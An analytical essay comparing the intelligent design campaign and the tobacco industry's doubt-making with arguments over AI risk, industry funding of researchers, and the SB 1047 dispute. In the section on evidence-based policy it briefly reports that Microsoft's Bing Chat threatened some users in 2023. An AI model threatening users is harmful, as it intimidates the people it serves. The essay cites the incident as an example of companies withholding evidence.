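# Manufactured Doubt About AI Risk: A Comparison with the Campaign for Intelligent Design

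## What Pennock found in the campaign for intelligent design

Intelligent design (ID) is the claim that an intelligent cause explains some features of living things better than evolution does. Phillip Johnson, then a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, led the movement that formed around this claim in the United States in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The movement was later based mainly at the Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank whose Center for Science and Culture is devoted to it. Almost all biologists reject ID. In 2002 the board of the American Association for the Advancement of Science passed a resolution that called ID unsuitable for science classes and asked the association's members to help school authorities understand why.

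Robert Pennock, a philosopher at Michigan State University, has criticised the intelligent design movement in print since the 1990s. In *Creationism and Intelligent Design*, Pennock (2003) explained to geneticists how the movement worked. He argued that it had been very successful despite producing almost no science.

AI safety research measures dangerous behaviour and abilities in AI systems or tries to prevent the harm they could do. Well-funded campaigns now dispute the dangers that motivate it. The question is whether those campaigns work the way the campaign for intelligent design did, and whether the people who warn about AI could be working the same way, since they also have wealthy funders and accuse their opponents of conspiring.

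American constitutional law explains a good deal of the ID movement's behaviour. In 1968 the Supreme Court struck down bans on teaching evolution. Creationists then asked for equal treatment for "creation science", which the Court rejected in Edwards v. Aguillard in 1987 because it judged creation science to be religion. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in dissent that the people of Louisiana had a right to present any scientific evidence against evolution to their pupils. Creationists, Pennock reports, read the dissent as a possible loophole. An objection to evolution might be allowed in biology classes if it was scientific rather than religious, so the movement needed to persuade school boards, and eventually judges, that its objection was scientific.

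### The Wedge strategy and its missing phase

The Discovery Institute's plan, called the Wedge, was to replace evolution, and with it materialism (the view that nothing exists beyond matter and physical forces), through research, publicity and cultural confrontation. Outsiders learned the details from a leaked internal manifesto, which reached the internet in 2000 according to Pennock and in 1999 according to other accounts. Its writers wanted "nothing less than the overthrow of materialism and its cultural legacies" and a theistic understanding of nature in its place. Christian fundamentalist philanthropists who shared this goal gave significant sums.

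The name describes the method. The movement's first proposals to school boards were vague and looked harmless, like the thin end of a wedge, and the harder demands came later. The vagueness also held the allies together. Young-earth creationists think God made the world 6,000 to 10,000 years ago, while old-earth creationists accept the geologists' billions of years, and the two camps disagree with each other about as much as they disagree with biologists. Johnson asked them to put off that quarrel until they had dealt with evolution. This made political sense, but it was an odd way to do science, because a theory about the history of life that leaves open whether that history lasted six thousand years or several billion contains very little that anyone could check.

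The manifesto planned the work in three phases. The first was scientific research, writing and publication. The second was "publicity and opinion-making", and the third was "cultural confrontation and renewal", which might include legal action where schools resisted.

Pennock found no sign that the first phase had been carried out. Searches of the scientific literature showed no progress. The institute's website advertised one-year research grants of up to $50,000 for fellows, but the fellows' articles there were mostly popular pieces and newspaper opinion, with no research papers even in draft. The manifesto named Paul Chien, a marine biologist, as the leader of its paleontology research. Chien had no expertise in paleontology and admitted to working on it "on the popular level".

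Even the movement's best-known scientist, the Lehigh University biochemist Michael Behe, had no scientific publications on ID. He argued in a popular book, *Darwin's Black Box* (1996), that some biological systems are "irreducibly complex", meaning that they stop working if any one part is removed, so evolution could not have assembled them one useful step at a time. Biologists answered that an earlier version of a system may have done a different job. The small bones of the mammalian middle ear, for example, started out as jawbones. In 2001 Behe conceded that the argument did not hold as first formulated and hoped to repair the definition in later work, but by 2003 Pennock had not seen a repair.

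Phases two and three went ahead regardless. The institute and its allies held conferences for opinion-makers, published books, wrote materials for teachers and won friendly coverage from conservative newspapers and radio. In May 2000 they gave Congress a briefing hosted by six of its members. Pennock concluded that the lack of scientific support had not prevented "considerable cultural success".

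Websites are weak evidence about research because scientists may publish elsewhere, so Brauer, Forrest and Gey (2005), in *Is It Science Yet?*, counted citations instead. (Matthew Brauer worked in genomics at Princeton, Barbara Forrest is a philosopher and Steven Gey was a professor of constitutional law.) For comparison, they chose an unorthodox idea that eventually won acceptance. Lynn Margulis proposed in the late 1960s that mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, descend from bacteria that moved into an ancient cell. Colleagues vehemently opposed the idea for years, until researchers found that mitochondria carry their own DNA, with the structure one would expect of a degenerate bacterium.

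By February 2004 scientists had cited Margulis's 1970 book 751 times. They had cited *Darwin's Black Box*, the most cited ID work, 50 times in eight years, often in papers written to refute it. Margulis's book had been out for a quarter of a century longer, but over a similar period four founding works of ID together drew fewer than half as many citations as hers alone. A search for four of ID's technical terms found at most 17 papers that used them in the ID sense, two of which were Behe's replies to critics, while a search for "endosymbiosis", the name of Margulis's idea, found 369.

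The low count shows that scientists were not arguing about ID. As Brauer and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that ID is false, because scientists can ignore a true idea. But the movement's next slogan depended on there being an argument among scientists.

### "Teach the controversy"

Stephen Meyer, the philosopher who directed the Center for Science and Culture, and his colleague John West brought the slogan "teach the controversy" to Ohio in 2002, when the state's Board of Education was revising its science standards. Pennock attributes its appeal to a double meaning. The slogan is true in the sense that Americans disagree about evolution on political and religious grounds. But a school board discussing the biology syllabus will naturally take it to mean that biologists disagree, without anyone having to state that falsehood.

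The campaign also benefits from people's sense of fairness, since most people think a school should present both sides where there are two. Pennock replies that this kind of fairness is the wrong standard for a science class, because scientists need evidence before they accept a conclusion. He adds that scientists should point out the two senses of "controversy" whenever someone confuses them.

An amendment to a federal education bill illustrates the wedge strategy. In 2001 Senator Rick Santorum of Pennsylvania proposed language, drafted by Johnson, that described evolution as controversial and asked science teachers to help students tell testable theories from philosophical claims. It did not mention ID. The Senate passed it without debate as a statement of opinion, with the support of Edward Kennedy, a liberal Democrat. The Discovery Institute announced that "the Darwinian monopoly on public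 science education" was coming to an end. The following year Santorum cited the amendment in a newspaper article backing ID's supporters in Ohio, and implied that Kennedy agreed. Kennedy wrote to the paper that ID "is not a genuine scientific theory" and had no place in science classes.

Ohio's board eventually asked that pupils learn how scientists "critically analyze aspects of evolutionary theory". It also voted unanimously to add that this did not mandate ID. The institute hailed the result as a win.

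Real disagreements among biologists made the slogan easier to sustain. Biologists argue about how fast evolution runs and how much of it natural selection explains, and Pennock complains that creationists were "only too happy" to quote the more extreme remarks as signs of a field in disarray. Brauer and colleagues describe one such case, in which three ID advocates, DeWolf, Meyer and DeForrest, wrote that natural selection does not seem able to produce new organs and cited a paper by Allen Orr and Jerry Coyne with the word "reassessment" in its title. Orr and Coyne thought that large mutations might matter more to adaptation than biologists had supposed, but they did not doubt that mutation and selection produce new structures. A school board member would struggle to spot the misuse, because the paper exists and Orr and Coyne do disagree with other biologists, though on a different question.

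### The Ohio bibliography

The same thing happened on a larger scale in March 2002, when Meyer and Jonathan Wells, another fellow of the institute, gave the Ohio board a bibliography of 44 scientific publications. The introduction described them as "dissenting viewpoints that challenge one or another aspect of neo-Darwinism", the standard modern theory of evolution. Pennock writes that many listeners assumed the publications were ID research, since Meyer and Wells were there to argue for including ID as an alternative.

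The National Center for Science Education, a group that defends the teaching of evolution, contacted the publications' authors. Those who replied had written 34 of the 44 publications. None thought their work was scientific evidence for ID or against evolution, and more than half called the institute's summaries of it "inaccurate and tendentious". After the group published these answers, the institute added a disclaimer to the online version, saying that it was not offering the list as evidence for ID or as a sign that the authors doubt evolution.

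The National Center is a party to the dispute, and its survey can't establish its conclusion that the list had no purpose except to mislead. One could defend the original wording as literally true, since a paper on the size of mutations does challenge "one or another aspect" of something. But readers don't have to trust the National Center to accept the survey's main result, because it is conceded in the disclaimer. Pennock also infers, it seems correctly, that if ID researchers had published any evidence for ID, Meyer and Wells would have listed it.

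### Explaining the silence

ID's advocates announced a scientific revolution, so they had to explain why scientists weren't interested in it. Pennock describes several ways they turned that lack of interest into a grievance.

One argument was an appeal to academic freedom. Pennock calls this a perversion of the concept, because academic freedom carries a duty to keep professional standards and ID does not meet the minimum. Another was a complaint of "viewpoint discrimination". The phrase comes from First Amendment law, where courts had sometimes let religious viewpoints into public schools, and Pennock thinks Johnson and others picked it for its possible use in court. Members of the movement developed the idea in a legal guidebook in 1999 and a law review article in 2000. Some people outside the movement sympathized with the complaint. Jay Wexler, a law professor and critic of ID, agreed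 that public schooling can make religion look unimportant and thought religious accounts of origins might have a place in social studies, but still rejected the argument for science classes.

Both rested on a claim about scientists' motives. Duane Gish, a veteran of the earlier creation science campaign, had said in the 1970s that most scientists accept evolution because they prefer a materialistic explanation of life. Johnson expanded this into the argument that evolution is a philosophical dogma that biologists enforce. Pennock answers by distinguishing two kinds of naturalism. One is a rule of method, under which scientists look only for natural causes because nobody can test a supernatural one. The other is the belief that nothing supernatural exists, which the rule doesn't require and which many biologists reject. The distinction matters because anyone who accepted the charge of dogma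 would give scientists' agreement no weight as evidence, and would see wider acceptance of evolution as a sign of stronger dogma.

The 2001 anthology *Intelligent Design Creationism and Its Critics* contains the fullest statement of this tactic. It describes ID's advocates as "manufacturing dissent" (p. 322) and says that Johnson, Behe and the biochemist Michael Denton depend partly on the notion that biologists are suppressing a debate. In their view, the lack of discussion and the near-universal rejection of their claims "must be due to the conspiracy among professional biologists", not to any fault in the claims.

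Matthew Brauer and Daniel Brumbaugh, a biologist at the American Museum of Natural History, wrote these words, though popular accounts credit them to Pennock, who edited the anthology. Brauer and colleagues cite the two men's chapter, "Biology Remystified", as pages 289 to 334, and Pennock lists the next chapter, by the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, as starting on page 339. Page 322 is therefore well within Brauer and Brumbaugh's chapter. In 2003 Pennock himself wrote about the missing research, the two senses of "controversy", the Ohio bibliography, and the appeals to academic freedom and viewpoint discrimination, but the explicit argument about conspiracy is Brauer and Brumbaugh's.

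The argument is strong because someone who believes in the conspiracy can fit any evidence to it. If journals print nothing on ID, that shows censorship, and if they print refutations, that shows hostility. Its weakness is that professions do sometimes shut out people who are right, or at least make their lives difficult, as Margulis found. So a complaint of suppression is not in itself a sign of bad faith. But Margulis had made a definite prediction that other people could test, and the tests settled the matter. ID's advocates complained of suppression instead of making such a prediction.

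### A petition, a journal editor and a film

The Discovery Institute's best-known petition is *A Scientific Dissent from Darwinism*. Its signatories, who numbered more than 600 by June 2006 according to the institute, say they are "skeptical of claims" that random mutation and natural selection can account for the complexity of life, and call for careful examination of the evidence. A convinced evolutionist could find little in the petition to object to. It does not mention ID or deny that species share ancestors, and biologists already recognise mechanisms besides mutation and selection, such as chance drift in small populations and mergers of the kind Margulis described. Brauer and colleagues compared the petition with a statement, signed by Johnson and Wells among others, from people who doubted that HIV causes AIDS. They found the two very similar, since both groups said that scientists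 had doubts and asked for another look at the evidence.

A petition doesn't show how many people declined to sign it, and a survey is better in this respect. The Texas Freedom Network's *What Scientists Really Think about the War on Evolution* reports a survey of biologists at every public university and college in Texas and at the 15 biggest private ones. Raymond Eve of the University of Texas at Arlington wrote the report, but the network, which campaigns against ID in schools, made the announcement that talk of controversy among mainstream scientists was "simply a fiction".

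Richard Sternberg, the editor of a small biology journal, became the movement's chief example of persecution. In 2004 his journal, the *Proceedings of the Biological Society of Washington*, printed a review article by Meyer in favour of ID. The society disowned the article and said that Sternberg had bypassed its usual procedure. Sternberg said that qualified referees had approved it, and complained of retaliation by colleagues at the Smithsonian Institution, where he held a research post. The Discovery Institute also took up the cause of Guillermo Gonzalez, an astronomer who did not get tenure at Iowa State University, and of Robert Marks, an engineer at Baylor University whose "Evolutionary Informatics Lab" lost its page on the university's website. Baylor later let Marks carry on in his own time and restore the site with a disclaimer, and the Discovery Institute nominated the site as "Banned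 Item of the Year".

Something did happen to the people in these cases, but the institute and its critics describe it differently. The institute blamed "Darwinian fundamentalists" with a blacklist. Its critics saw a profession applying its ordinary standards to poor work, or an employer deciding what went out under its name. Choosing between these accounts requires the details of each case, and the institute's handling of details does not inspire confidence. In 2007, one of its writers stated that a federal judge had banned the textbook *Of Pandas and People* from science classrooms in Dover, Pennsylvania, when the judge had made no order about the book.

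*Expelled: No Intelligence Allowed*, a 2008 film presented by the actor Ben Stein, included several of the stories. It also linked evolution to Nazism, and the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights organisation, called its use of the Holocaust outrageous.

The institute describes its position in much milder terms. It says it opposes any requirement to teach ID and wants students to learn "more about evolution, not less", including the theory's weaknesses and unresolved questions. It also says that teachers who choose to discuss ID should be able to do so "free from persecution or intimidation", and that opinion polls show most Americans agree. Each of these aims is reasonable on its own, but the position rests on the assumption that biologists would recognise the weaknesses, which the Ohio survey had given reason to doubt.

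The institute did not always conceal its purpose. In 2001 its president, Bruce Chapman, told the *Seattle Weekly* that he wanted to resist genetic explanations of behaviour, which he thought undermined personal responsibility. Yet Pennock reports that activists would "adamantly deny in public forums" that they were promoting creationism, while their writings and speeches to supporters made the religious basis clear. An attentive reader could discover the purpose, but a school board in a public meeting would hear about critical thinking. The Center for Science and Culture was originally called the Center for the Renewal of Science and Culture, and the religious imagery on its banners grew fainter over the years. Even the Templeton Foundation, which had once paid for conferences and courses on ID, eventually turned down requests for more, and its senior vice-president, Charles Harper, complained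 that the institute was political.

### The ruling in Kitzmiller v. Dover

Pennock expected in 2003 that the dispute would soon reach a courtroom, and in 2005 it did. The Dover school board had adopted a statement for biology classes that referred pupils to *Of Pandas and People*, and parents sued. After a six-week trial, Judge John E. Jones III ruled in *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* that ID is not science and that the board had acted to advance religion.

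Jones also found that ID's backers had tried to avoid scientific scrutiny by asking schools to "teach the controversy" but not ID itself. He called this tactic "at best disingenuous, and at worst a canard". Their goal, he found, was to replace evolutionary theory with ID, not to encourage critical thought.

Much of the support for this came from the board's own witnesses. Behe agreed under cross-examination that no advocate of ID had published a peer-reviewed article giving a rigorous account, with experiments or calculations, of how any biological system was designed. In 1996 he had claimed that science would never explain the evolution of the immune system. The parents' lawyers produced 58 peer-reviewed publications, nine books and several textbook chapters on the subject, and Behe said that they were not "good enough". As for critical thinking, the judge noted that teaching about evolution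 in Dover had shrunk before the policy existed. After a board member questioned the biology teachers in 2003, one stopped using videos on evolution and another gave up an exercise in which pupils drew a timeline of species along the hallway.

The Discovery Institute's stated policy was against requiring schools to teach ID, but it was still involved in the affair. One of its lawyers had contacted a member of the board, and the institute had sent a book and recordings that the member passed on for the science teachers. Two of its lawyers had also briefed the board in a closed session.

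In one respect, the ruling adds less to Pennock's account than it might seem, because Pennock and Forrest both testified at the trial and the judge's conclusions are partly theirs. Writers from the Discovery Institute attacked the ruling in the *Montana Law Review*. In *Disaster in Dover*, Irons (2007) replied that Jones, after 21 days of testimony from 33 witnesses, had anticipated and answered all their charges, but Irons was not neutral either. Behe's admissions are stronger evidence than any of this, because he was the movement's leading scientist and made them under oath and against its interest.

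### Ceccarelli's definition of a manufactured controversy

ID is an unusual case because it faces a constitutional obstacle that most campaigns do not. In *Manufactured scientific controversy*, Ceccarelli (2011), who studies the rhetoric of science at the University of Washington, compared ID with scepticism about global warming and the denial that HIV causes AIDS to find what they share. Ceccarelli defines a manufactured controversy as one in which speakers try to promote or delay a public policy "by announcing that there is an ongoing scientific debate" on a matter where an overwhelming scientific consensus exists. A scientific consensus here means agreement among the relevant experts, based on evidence they have examined and tested independently.

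The words "promote or delay" cover two uses of the same trick, as Ceccarelli argued in *Controversy Over Uncertainty* (2010). An "epistemological filibuster" delays a policy by claiming that the government should wait because the science is unsettled. Campaigns of manufactured doubt, such as the tobacco industry's about smoking, do this. A "fairplay wedge" promotes a policy, and ID is the example, since its advocates wanted schools to do something new. Both depend on institutions that expect two sides to every question. Scientists look dogmatic if they refuse to debate, but if they agree, they help create the impression of two equal camps. The charge of suppression makes their position harder because it discredits peer review, which scientists would normally use to show that one camp has the better evidence.

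Intent is harder to establish than disagreement. An earlier definition of Ceccarelli's required that a manufactured controversy be "motivated by profit or extreme ideology". In *How are controversies manufactured?*, a 2024 University of Washington conversation, Ceccarelli said that interested parties had "basically just lied to the public" about the state of the science. That charge needs some care when applied to ID, because Johnson and Meyer gave every sign of believing in design. They misrepresented the opinion of biologists, which people can do in the service of a sincere belief. Ceccarelli notes that scholars usually establish such motives from leaked plans like the Wedge manifesto, and less often by catching a speaker in an inconsistency. As president of South Africa, for example, Thabo Mbeki withheld HIV drugs because of scientific uncertainty, though he had argued before taking office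 that patients should get even unproven ones.

The label is also easy to apply to opponents, and people who defend a consensus hire publicists too. *Understanding Manufactroversies*, a review of David Harker's book on the subject, reports that the earlier definition appeared in 2008 as part of a campaign against *Expelled*, and that a marketing and advertising agency coined the word it defined, "manufactroversy".

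### Five tests

The history of intelligent design suggests five tests for other campaigns. The first matters most because, by Ceccarelli's definition, a dispute that really divides experts is not manufactured, however badly its participants behave. The other four concern conduct also found in honest causes, so meeting only one of them proves little.

1. The experts agree. People with the relevant knowledge overwhelmingly hold one view, on evidence they have tested independently. Surveys and the research literature can establish this, and petitions cannot. For evolution the answer is plain; for AI the extent of agreement is itself in dispute.

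2. Campaigners stage the dispute for outsiders. They take it to school boards, legislators and voters, describe it there as a debate among scientists, and make little effort to have that debate with scientists. Public advocacy on its own does not count, or the American Association for the Advancement of Science would fail as well.

3. Little research stands behind the dissent. The thing to look for is published work that makes claims others can check. Popular books, rebuttals and other people's papers under a new description, as in Ohio, do not qualify.

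4. Dissenters explain missing peer support by suppression. Since suppression does occur, the test turns on whether they can document it, with a named decision and the reasons for it, or whether the silence of their peers is the only evidence they offer.

5. The campaign hides its real purpose or its sponsor. The way to find out is to compare what campaigners tell their donors and supporters with what they tell the public. A strong motive that they state openly, to everyone, does not meet this test.

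## The view that the AI industry repeats the tobacco industry's doubt campaign

People who accuse the AI industry of manufacturing doubt usually compare it with the cigarette companies, and rarely mention intelligent design. To manufacture doubt is to create or amplify uncertainty about a hazard on behalf of those who profit when its regulation is delayed. The cigarette companies did this for about fifty years. Historians know how in unusual detail because the companies' internal papers later became public.

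### The tobacco campaign

By 1953 medical researchers had published solid evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and the popular press had begun to report it. On 14 December that year the heads of nearly all the big American cigarette makers met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, and the next day they consulted a public relations firm, according to Trinity College's *Fake News*, an online history of disinformation. The firm's head, John W. Hill, convinced them that it was better to support science than to shun it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. An industry body that paid for research would look responsible, while more advertising would look self-interested. The body could also back the few scientists who doubted the link with cancer and steer others towards different questions.

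The companies announced the new body in January 1954 in a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), which compares the tobacco and technology industries, puts the advertisement's readership at 43 million. A surviving draft shows that the companies cut "unquestioned" from a description of the cancer researchers' professional standing. In the revision, they called the doubters "eminent" and, because there were only a handful of them, wrote "many" instead of giving the number.

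The tobacco companies publicly called for more research, and they did pay for it. By 1986 their research council claimed to have spent more than $130 million and produced nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The people who approved grants were usually lawyers, and they rejected proposals which accepted that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. They favored studies of other possible causes of lung disease, such as keeping pet birds. In 1978 Theodore Sterling, a mathematician, published an article suggesting that hazards at work might explain illnesses blamed on cigarettes. He did not disclose in it that the industry was paying him, which came out later in court.

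The campaign's best-known sentence, "Doubt is our product", comes from a 1969 document of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. The document describes doubt as the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and as "the means of establishing a controversy". According to SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, it was a marketing proposal for cigarette advertisements with editorial text beside the picture, probably written by a brand supervisor named Robert Pittman. A 1972 memo, also reproduced by SourceWatch, is better evidence of the whole industry's strategy. In it, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, told the institute's president that for nearly twenty years the industry's single strategy had consisted of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the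 companies had run "a massive 50-year scheme to defraud the public".

By then the companies needed a different defence, because dying smokers were suing them. Robert Proctor, a historian at Stanford, described it in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007). The companies argued that everybody had always known smoking was bad for you, though nobody had proof, so anyone who started in 1962 was solely responsible for the harm.

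In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway made tobacco the model for other cases. They traced the same methods through the disputes over acid rain, the ozone layer and global warming, and found that some of the same people, including the physicist Fred Singer, took part in several of them. Money did not motivate all of these scientists, many of whom feared that environmental regulation was a step towards socialism. Later writers adopted the idea of a "playbook" that one industry passes to the next, and *Social Studies of Science and denialism* credits it to Oreskes and Conway among others.

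### Doubt without a rival theory

Unlike ID's advocates, who wanted to promote a policy, the cigarette companies wanted only to delay one, so they didn't need their own theory of what causes lung cancer. They only needed the question to stay open, and every honest study of some other cause helped keep it open.

Manufactured doubt is harder to detect when the industry behind it also funds good research. Counting publications exposed the weakness of ID, but the same count would have made the tobacco industry look like a generous funder of medical research. In some respects it was one, and Abdalla and Abdalla accept that much of the research it paid for was good. Detecting the problem required knowing who chose the projects and why, or comparing the industry's public statements with what independent researchers had already found.

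Anyone who brings the same charge against AI companies therefore has to show that doubt about AI risk serves the companies' interest in delay, which is easy. They also have to show that the companies or their allies are producing or amplifying that doubt, and that it would be weaker without them.

### Baum's forecast

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, raised the possibility in 2018, when AI was much less capable and hardly anyone was trying to regulate it. Baum was writing about people who doubted that anyone would build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, or that it would be dangerous. He called scepticism "politicized" when its purpose is something other than understanding the subject better.

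Baum found little of it at the time. The sceptics ran no advertising campaigns and mostly argued politely, often in academic journals. But he did see hints of it. Some AI researchers played down grand predictions because their field had lost funding after earlier hype. Some public intellectuals, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker, seemed to have fitted their view of AI to a larger story about human progress. A few executives, among them Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, had a business reason to present software as harmless. Baum said he could not document these people's motives.

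He expected that if advanced AI became profitable and regulation threatened the profits, companies would have the motive and the money for a campaign on the scale of tobacco's. He also expected it to work better than tobacco's, for several reasons. The people who know most about AI are the people who build it, as if the agronomists who grow tobacco had been the experts on cancer. Many computer scientists were already sceptical without being paid to be, which would make them persuasive. Nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would be catastrophic, so the uncertainty would last. And some of the companies own the platforms where the public gets its news.

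Baum correctly forecast the money, which has since gone to paid influencers and super PACs (political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). But he took no position on whether the sceptics were right, and he allowed that politicised scepticism might do some good by stopping a bad regulation. He also noted that companies might instead express concern about AI to look responsible. Of 45 projects then working towards general AI, only two dismissed the risks.

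### Who pays the professors

Abdalla and Abdalla asked whether technology companies had the kind of influence over universities that tobacco companies once had. The name of their study plays on Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit friendly scientists. They listed the 267 tenure-track research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, and searched their websites and CVs for ties to any of 14 companies, including Google, Facebook and OpenAI. They looked separately at the 49 professors who had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI since 2015. They couldn't find enough information to tell whether many of the professors had ties, so the result depends on whether one counts them.

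| Group and type of tie | Share of professors whose ties were known | Share of the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| All 267, direct research funding or award | 52% (77 of 149) | 29% |
| All 267, any tie, including past jobs and student funding | 84% (125 of 148) | 47% |
| 49 with an ethics paper, direct research funding or award | 58% (19 of 33) | 39% |
| 49 with an ethics paper, any tie | 97% (32 of 33) | 65% |

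The 97% figure is the most widely repeated. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, a popular version of the tobacco argument, gives it as the share of all ethics faculty at these universities, but it covers only those whose ties, or lack of them, were known. The true share could be anywhere from 65% to 98%, and even the low end is high. But "any tie" includes a summer internship or a doctoral fellowship decades ago, and these are four of the richest departments in the world, as Abdalla and Abdalla point out.

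The study also found that 10 of 17 position papers on AI and society in *Nature* and *Science* had an author with a financial tie to one of the companies. It did not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote, so it shows that the companies had an opportunity to influence the papers, but not whether they did. Researchers have made that comparison many times in medicine and found that sponsored studies tend to favour the sponsor. Funding probably influences computer scientists too.

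Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that the companies intend to influence academia, because they cannot prove it and because they think money would bias research even if nobody intended it to. They also admit that they chose the tobacco comparison partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, because colleagues had been slow to see any problem with the funding. That may be an effective way to get computer scientists to think about conflicts of interest, but it is also a reason for readers to discount the comparison a little, since part of its force comes from what they already feel about cigarettes.

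Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) go further in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, writing that "industry-driven manipulation of scientific research into information technologies is already well underway". Their article argues from a survey of examples, not a new study, and some of the examples are good. Leaked documents support the claims of four Meta employees that the company hid research on risks to children who used its virtual reality headsets. Meta says it deleted data only to protect minors' privacy. While taking part in research on the 2020 election, Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, and readers of the published papers learned this only afterwards. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting filters on a factory's chimneys while someone measures the pollution.

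Another of their examples concerns the choice of statistical standards. Researchers paid people to leave Facebook before the 2020 election and found a 2.6% drop in votes for Donald Trump among them. The p-value, roughly the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if leaving had no effect, was 0.015. The researchers then corrected for having tested many outcomes at once, which raised the p-value to 0.076, and reported the effect as not significant. Researchers at Meta had earlier accepted any p-value below 0.1 as evidence that Facebook improved people's well-being. Both standards are defensible, and the stricter one is usually better. But if researchers apply the looser standard to benefits and the stricter one to harms, the literature will make the product look safer than it is.

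Nearly all of this evidence comes from social media. The main example from AI is Timnit Gebru, a researcher who lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Google fired her for refusing to retract it, while Google maintained that she had resigned. They add that AI companies advertise benefits such as better diagnoses and crop yields, but most companies would advertise the benefits of their products. The rest of their argument is that other industries have distorted research, so "we should expect much the same" from search engines and AI. That expectation is sensible, and several AI companies also run social media platforms, but it falls well short of showing that AI research is already being manipulated.

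### The quarrel over "evidence-based" policy

The most direct accusation grew out of a dispute over SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to write and follow safety plans. Opponents said the bill addressed dangers nobody had observed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

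In the same month, seventeen researchers, mostly well-known computer scientists, published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), which set out the academic case for putting evidence first. They wrote that scientists understand the risks of AI poorly, and that a law aimed at a poorly understood risk "may lead to more negative consequences than positive outcomes" (version hosted by Stanford RegLab). A rule might miss the real danger, or burden useful research for no benefit. They argued that the more a policy commits a government, the better the evidence for it should be. In the meantime they wanted more research on risks, more openness from developers and better monitoring of harm after release. They also wanted a blueprint matching possible future findings with policy responses, so that governments would know in advance what to do if a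 danger appeared.

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, agreed with the blueprint but was suspicious of the slogan. It argued that a rule that waits for evidence of a catastrophe will always come too late, because the catastrophe will already have happened. Transformer preferred "if-then commitments", under which a company agrees beforehand to have certain safeguards in place if tests show that a model has a dangerous capability, such as guiding an amateur in making a biological weapon. SB 1047 would have required companies to write such commitments and honour them. Transformer argued that anyone who sincerely wants evidence should be willing to say what evidence would be enough, and that it was fair to wonder whether those who refused were interested in "merely forestalling any regulation at all".

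Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make a historical argument for this suspicion in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" in which industry promoted biased science and told the public that there wasn't yet enough evidence to act, first on tobacco, then on acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. To show the likeness, they print three quotations with the subject blacked out and invite readers to guess the source. A cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Fred Singer wrote in 1990 that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The other quotation comes from a 2024 letter against SB 1047, in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues wrote that the risks might justify precaution but "current evidence suggests otherwise".

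The quotations sound alike, but people also use much the same words to ask for evidence when there really isn't any. The doctor's advice was bad because the evidence on smoking was already strong. The Surgeon General had published a report on it the year before. The comparison with Lofgren holds only if the evidence of catastrophic risk from AI was also strong in 2024, which Casper and colleagues do not try to show. Transformer, which supported the bill, conceded that AI had not yet helped anyone carry out a catastrophic attack.

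Their better argument is that a government that waits for evidence will get a biased sample of it. Companies hold much of the evidence and publish what suits them. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat began threatening some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing an account of what had gone wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and others come without warning, like the fault that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* after nine successful flights.

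Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, as nutrition labeling rules do for food companies. Casper and colleagues concede that ignorance can be a good reason to put off substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because those rules produce the missing information. They list fifteen process rules, including registration of large models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025, they wrote that the United States had only one of the fifteen in place, a government AI institute.

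This concession limits the tobacco comparison. Casper and colleagues end with a remark by S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who turned against the company: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". If that were always true, they would be wrong to accept the demand for proof in the case of substantive rules.

They also accused Bommasani and colleagues of hiding conflicts of interest. Five of the seventeen had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. Joelle Pineau was a vice president for AI research at Meta, and the other four had co-founded AI or data companies. The original statement listed only universities. In October 2024 its writers added a note that some of them had "unlisted affiliations", without naming the people or the companies. This was a lapse, particularly in an article meant for policymakers,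 but a smaller one than Sterling's. Pineau's job at Meta was public knowledge, whereas it took a lawsuit to reveal who was paying Sterling.

The two sides were also on better terms than the accusation suggests. Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani and Dawn Song, another of the seventeen, for helpful discussions. Song had earlier written an article with Krueger and others on managing extreme AI risks. Both Bommasani and Casper had worked on the International AI Safety Report, a review for governments of the evidence on AI's dangers, whereas the people the tobacco industry hired to raise doubts did not usually help write the Surgeon General's reports.

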